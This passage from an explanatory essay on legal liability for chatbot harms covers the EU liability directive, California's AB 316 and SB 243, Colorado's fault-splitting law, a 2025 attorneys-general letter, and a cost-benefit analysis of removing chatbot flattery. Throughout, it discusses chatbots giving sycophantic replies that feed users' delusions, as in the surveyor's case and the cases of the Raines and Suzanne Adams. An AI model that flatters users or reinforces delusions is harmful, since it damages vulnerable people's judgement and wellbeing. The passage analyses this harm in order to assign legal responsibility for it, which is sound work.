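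If a third person also contributed, such as a brother-in-law who urged the surveyor to patent his idea, the company's liability to the surveyor stays the same. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. For most joint failures between a user and a chatbot, the directive therefore makes it easier to prove the company's part and leaves national courts to decide how far the user's part should reduce his compensation.

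California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. A company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault. The rule would make little difference to a company in the surveyor's case, because it would rather blame him than its own model.

SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referral to crisis services, and must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger. The law has no rule about delusions, so it would help the surveyor less than it would a family like the Raines whose harm came after it took effect.

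Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law, such as a claim over an automated decision to refuse somebody a job. It would not apply to a chatbot user's illness.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, and direct notice to users who had been exposed to harmful replies. The letter isn't a law, so ignoring it isn't in itself illegal. But it may still matter in court, because a company that received it will struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the danger.

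### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to do so. Judge Learned Hand had earlier given a related test for carelessness. It is careless to omit a precaution that costs B if it would have prevented a loss of size L with probability P, and

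B < P × L.

To apply this to chatbots, take the invented rates and suppose that one user in a hundred is vulnerable and that each case of serious harm costs 100,000 dollars. The flattering chatbot then causes 1.15 more cases per 10,000 users than the blunt one, or 11.50 dollars of extra harm per user. If the company could remove the flattery for 2 dollars per user, it would be careless not to do so.

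A vulnerable user might be able to prevent the harm even more cheaply, but only if he knew he was vulnerable. His extra risk is 16 in 10,000, which is worth 160 dollars, and an hour with somebody who knows number theory might cost him 30. If only vulnerable users paid for that hour, the cost would average 30 cents across all users. If nobody can tell who is vulnerable, everyone has to pay the 30 dollars, which is far more than the average user's expected harm. A delusional spiral also weakens the judgement a person would need to recognise it. The case for holding the company liable therefore depends more on the difference in knowledge between the company and its users than on the company's wealth.

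The argument is therefore weaker against users who do know, such as those who have already been through a spiral, and comparative fault lets a jury account for that.

The main objection to liability is that it could drive useful services off the market. Suppose late-night conversation is worth 20 dollars to the average user, of which the company collects only 5 in fees. If the company had to pay for all the harm from flattery and could not remove the flattery, each user would cost it 11.50 dollars, and it would withdraw a service that did more good than harm. It might also turn away anyone who mentioned feeling low. This is a real danger for free or cheap products, because the company pays for the harm but doesn't collect most of the benefit.

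The objection applies mainly to making companies pay for every injury that involves a chatbot, and less to making them pay only where a safer design was worth its cost. If removing the flattery costs 2 dollars, the company can do it, keep the service open and still earn 3. The drawback is that people whom the blunter chatbot would also have harmed get nothing, although some of them may be as badly off as the surveyor.

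The other worry is that users will stop taking care if somebody else pays. It is hard to believe that anyone would risk psychosis for compensation that might arrive years later. The worry is more serious for a healthy person who puts his savings into a chatbot's investment tip and expects to sue if it fails, but reducing his compensation for his own fault gives him some reason to be careful. The worry hardly applies to a victim like Suzanne Adams, who was not using the chatbot and had little chance to guard against what it told her son.
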